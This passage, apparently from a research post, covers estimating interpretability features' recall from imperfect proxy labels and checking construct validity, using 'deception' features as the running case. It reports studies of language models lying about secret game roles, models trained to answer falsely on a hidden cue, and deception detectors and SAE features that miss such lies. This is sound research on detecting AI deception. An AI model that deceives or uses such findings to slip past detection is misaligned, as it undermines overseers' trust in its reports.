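Suppose B still finds 650 of the 1,300 instances, but 600 of them are among the 900 that activate the feature, because both B and the feature respond to formal wording. A finds 80% of the instances, regardless of whether B or the feature detects them. Both A and B find 520 of the instances, and the feature is active on 480 of these, so the model estimates the feature's recall at 0.92 instead of 0.69 and the number of tokens with the concept at 975 instead of 1,300. In effect, these estimates describe a different concept, defined by what the feature and B have in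 common.

Egami and Shin's method suggests a better approach. They study social-science questions, such as whether officials hide certain complaints, and let each proxy's error rates depend on the outcome under study and on measured properties of the text, such as its length. The proxies need to be independent only after accounting for these. The equivalent for a feature is to fit one latent-class model to the tokens that activate it and another to the tokens that don't. In the example, with A, B and C as the proxies, the first model would estimate 900 instances and the second 400, giving the correct recall of 0.69. B's bias toward formal wording doesn't distort this estimate because B's recall can differ between the two groups. But this approach requires three proxies besides the feature, and they must not share errors within either group.

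### How well the method works

In August 2026, Egami and Shin tested their method on simulated labels modelled on a study of 12,973 political advertisements. They estimated how much the advertisements' tone differed between Facebook and television, and compared their method with treating the proxies' majority vote as the truth. With three proxies, the 95% confidence intervals from majority voting contained the true value in only 1.8% of 500 simulations, compared with 94.8% for their method. With 15 proxies, the figure for majority voting rose to only 53.8%. Adding more imperfect labels didn't make the majority vote safe to treat as the truth, even though the proxies' errors were independent by design.

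Egami and Shin then tried real data, where nobody could guarantee independence. They had three language models label 1,412 online complaints from China, which experts had already labelled by whether each accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. They estimated how such accusations were related to whether officials reported the complaint upwards.

| Labels | Estimate | Share of 95% intervals containing the expert-based value |
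|---|---|---|
| Experts, all complaints | −1.04 | – |
| One language model at a time | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Three language models, new method | −0.84 | 86% |
| Language models plus 500 expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |

The new method did much better than any single model, but its intervals were still too narrow. Shared errors are a plausible reason, especially as two of the three models were versions of GPT-4. Adding the 500 expert labels, which covered about a third of the complaints, gave reliable intervals without any assumption about the models' errors. For a feature that matters to a study, a few hundred adjudicated tokens are probably more useful than a third or fourth proxy.

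### Convergent and discriminant validity

All the methods so far assume that the proxies are meant to measure the same thing. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that the Dawid–Skene model assigns one true class to each item. If one proxy for "legal text" includes newspaper reports of trials and another excludes them, the model will treat the difference as error, although both may be perfectly accurate under their own definitions.

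Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades because they can't observe traits such as extraversion directly. They ask whether a measurement has construct validity, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes as whether it accurately reflects what it is meant to measure. One kind of evidence is convergent validity, where different measurements of the same concept correlate strongly. Another is discriminant validity, where measurements of different concepts correlate less strongly.

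In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several concepts by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. In the invented example below, people and a language model each label a set of answers for two concepts, falsehood and intent to mislead. The last row gives the correlation between a feature interpreted as "deception" and each set of labels.

| | Falsehood, people | Falsehood, model | Intent, people | Intent, model |
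|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood, model | 0.70 | | | |
| Intent, people | 0.35 | 0.30 | | |
| Intent, model | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.45 | |
| Feature | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The two sets of falsehood labels agree well, with a correlation of 0.70. The model's intent labels are more suspect, because they correlate more with its own falsehood labels (0.60) than with people's intent labels (0.45). The model may be marking answers as intentionally misleading mainly because they are false. The feature's full row of correlations suggests that it detects falsehood, but a researcher who had only the model's intent labels would see a correlation of 0.45 with the feature and might conclude that it detects intent.

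Base rates limit how high the correlation between two labels can be. If 10% of answers are false and 1% are intended to mislead, the correlation between those labels can't exceed 0.30, even if every answer intended to mislead is false. A low correlation between a rare label and a common one is therefore weak evidence that they measure unrelated things.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 56 benchmarks, using the scores of 53 language models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues point out that when two benchmarks agree weakly, one of them may be invalid, or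 they may define the concept in different but reasonable ways. The only way to tell which is to read their definitions and examples.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) includes a similar test for features. One of its scores is close to 1 if a feature predicts only one of a set of known concepts, and lower if it predicts several. But a feature for falsehood would look perfectly selective for "deception" if nobody had labelled falsehood separately.

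### Three labels for deception

"Deception," for example, covers several concepts, so researchers could test a "deception" feature against at least three different labels: whether an answer is false, whether its author intended to mislead, and whether a judge considers it dishonest.

| Answer from a language model | False statement | Intent to mislead | Judged dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong date, given by mistake | yes | no | only if the judge takes the mistake for a lie |
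| A true sales figure, chosen to hide a loss | no | yes | only if the judge can find out about the loss |
| A false answer that the user requested as an example | yes | no | probably not |
| A false denial of its secret role in a game | yes | yes | yes |

False statements are the easiest to label, since people can check them against facts. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a narrower label, knowing falsehood, which requires the model to believe that its statement is false. Belief is generally hard to establish, so the study accepts certain kinds of evidence, such as a tool result in the conversation that contradicts the answer. The study deliberately leaves out intent and statements that are misleading but true.

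A model can say something it knows is false without intending to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models often state falsehoods without trying to mislead anyone, and that training can make them produce false statements that have little to do with their beliefs. Labels for falsehood are therefore an unreliable substitute for labels of intent, even when they are all correct.

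*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) used the third kind of label. A language model read each question, the tested model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer, then judged whether the tested model's answer was an attempt to mislead. Its instructions excluded ordinary mistakes. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators (F1 of 0.92), but the language model and the annotators both had to infer intent from the text, so they could share the same errors.

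How well a detector performs can depend on the label used to test it. Asad and colleagues asked models how likely their own answers were to be correct, and treated low ratings as a sign of deception. Against the judge's labels, the AUC was as high as 0.99 when the models were told to answer falsely and 0.89 when they deceived without being told to. Another experiment used factual falsehood as the label and tested models trained to give false answers whenever an irrelevant cue appeared, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models rated their false answers as probably correct, which made the detector less useful. Because the two experiments used different models as well as different labels, the labels explain at most part of the change.

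*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features auto-labelled for deception mostly did not activate when language models lied about their role in a game. This is evidence against the claim that those features detect a model's own lies, but they may still detect text about lying, which someone could also label "deception".
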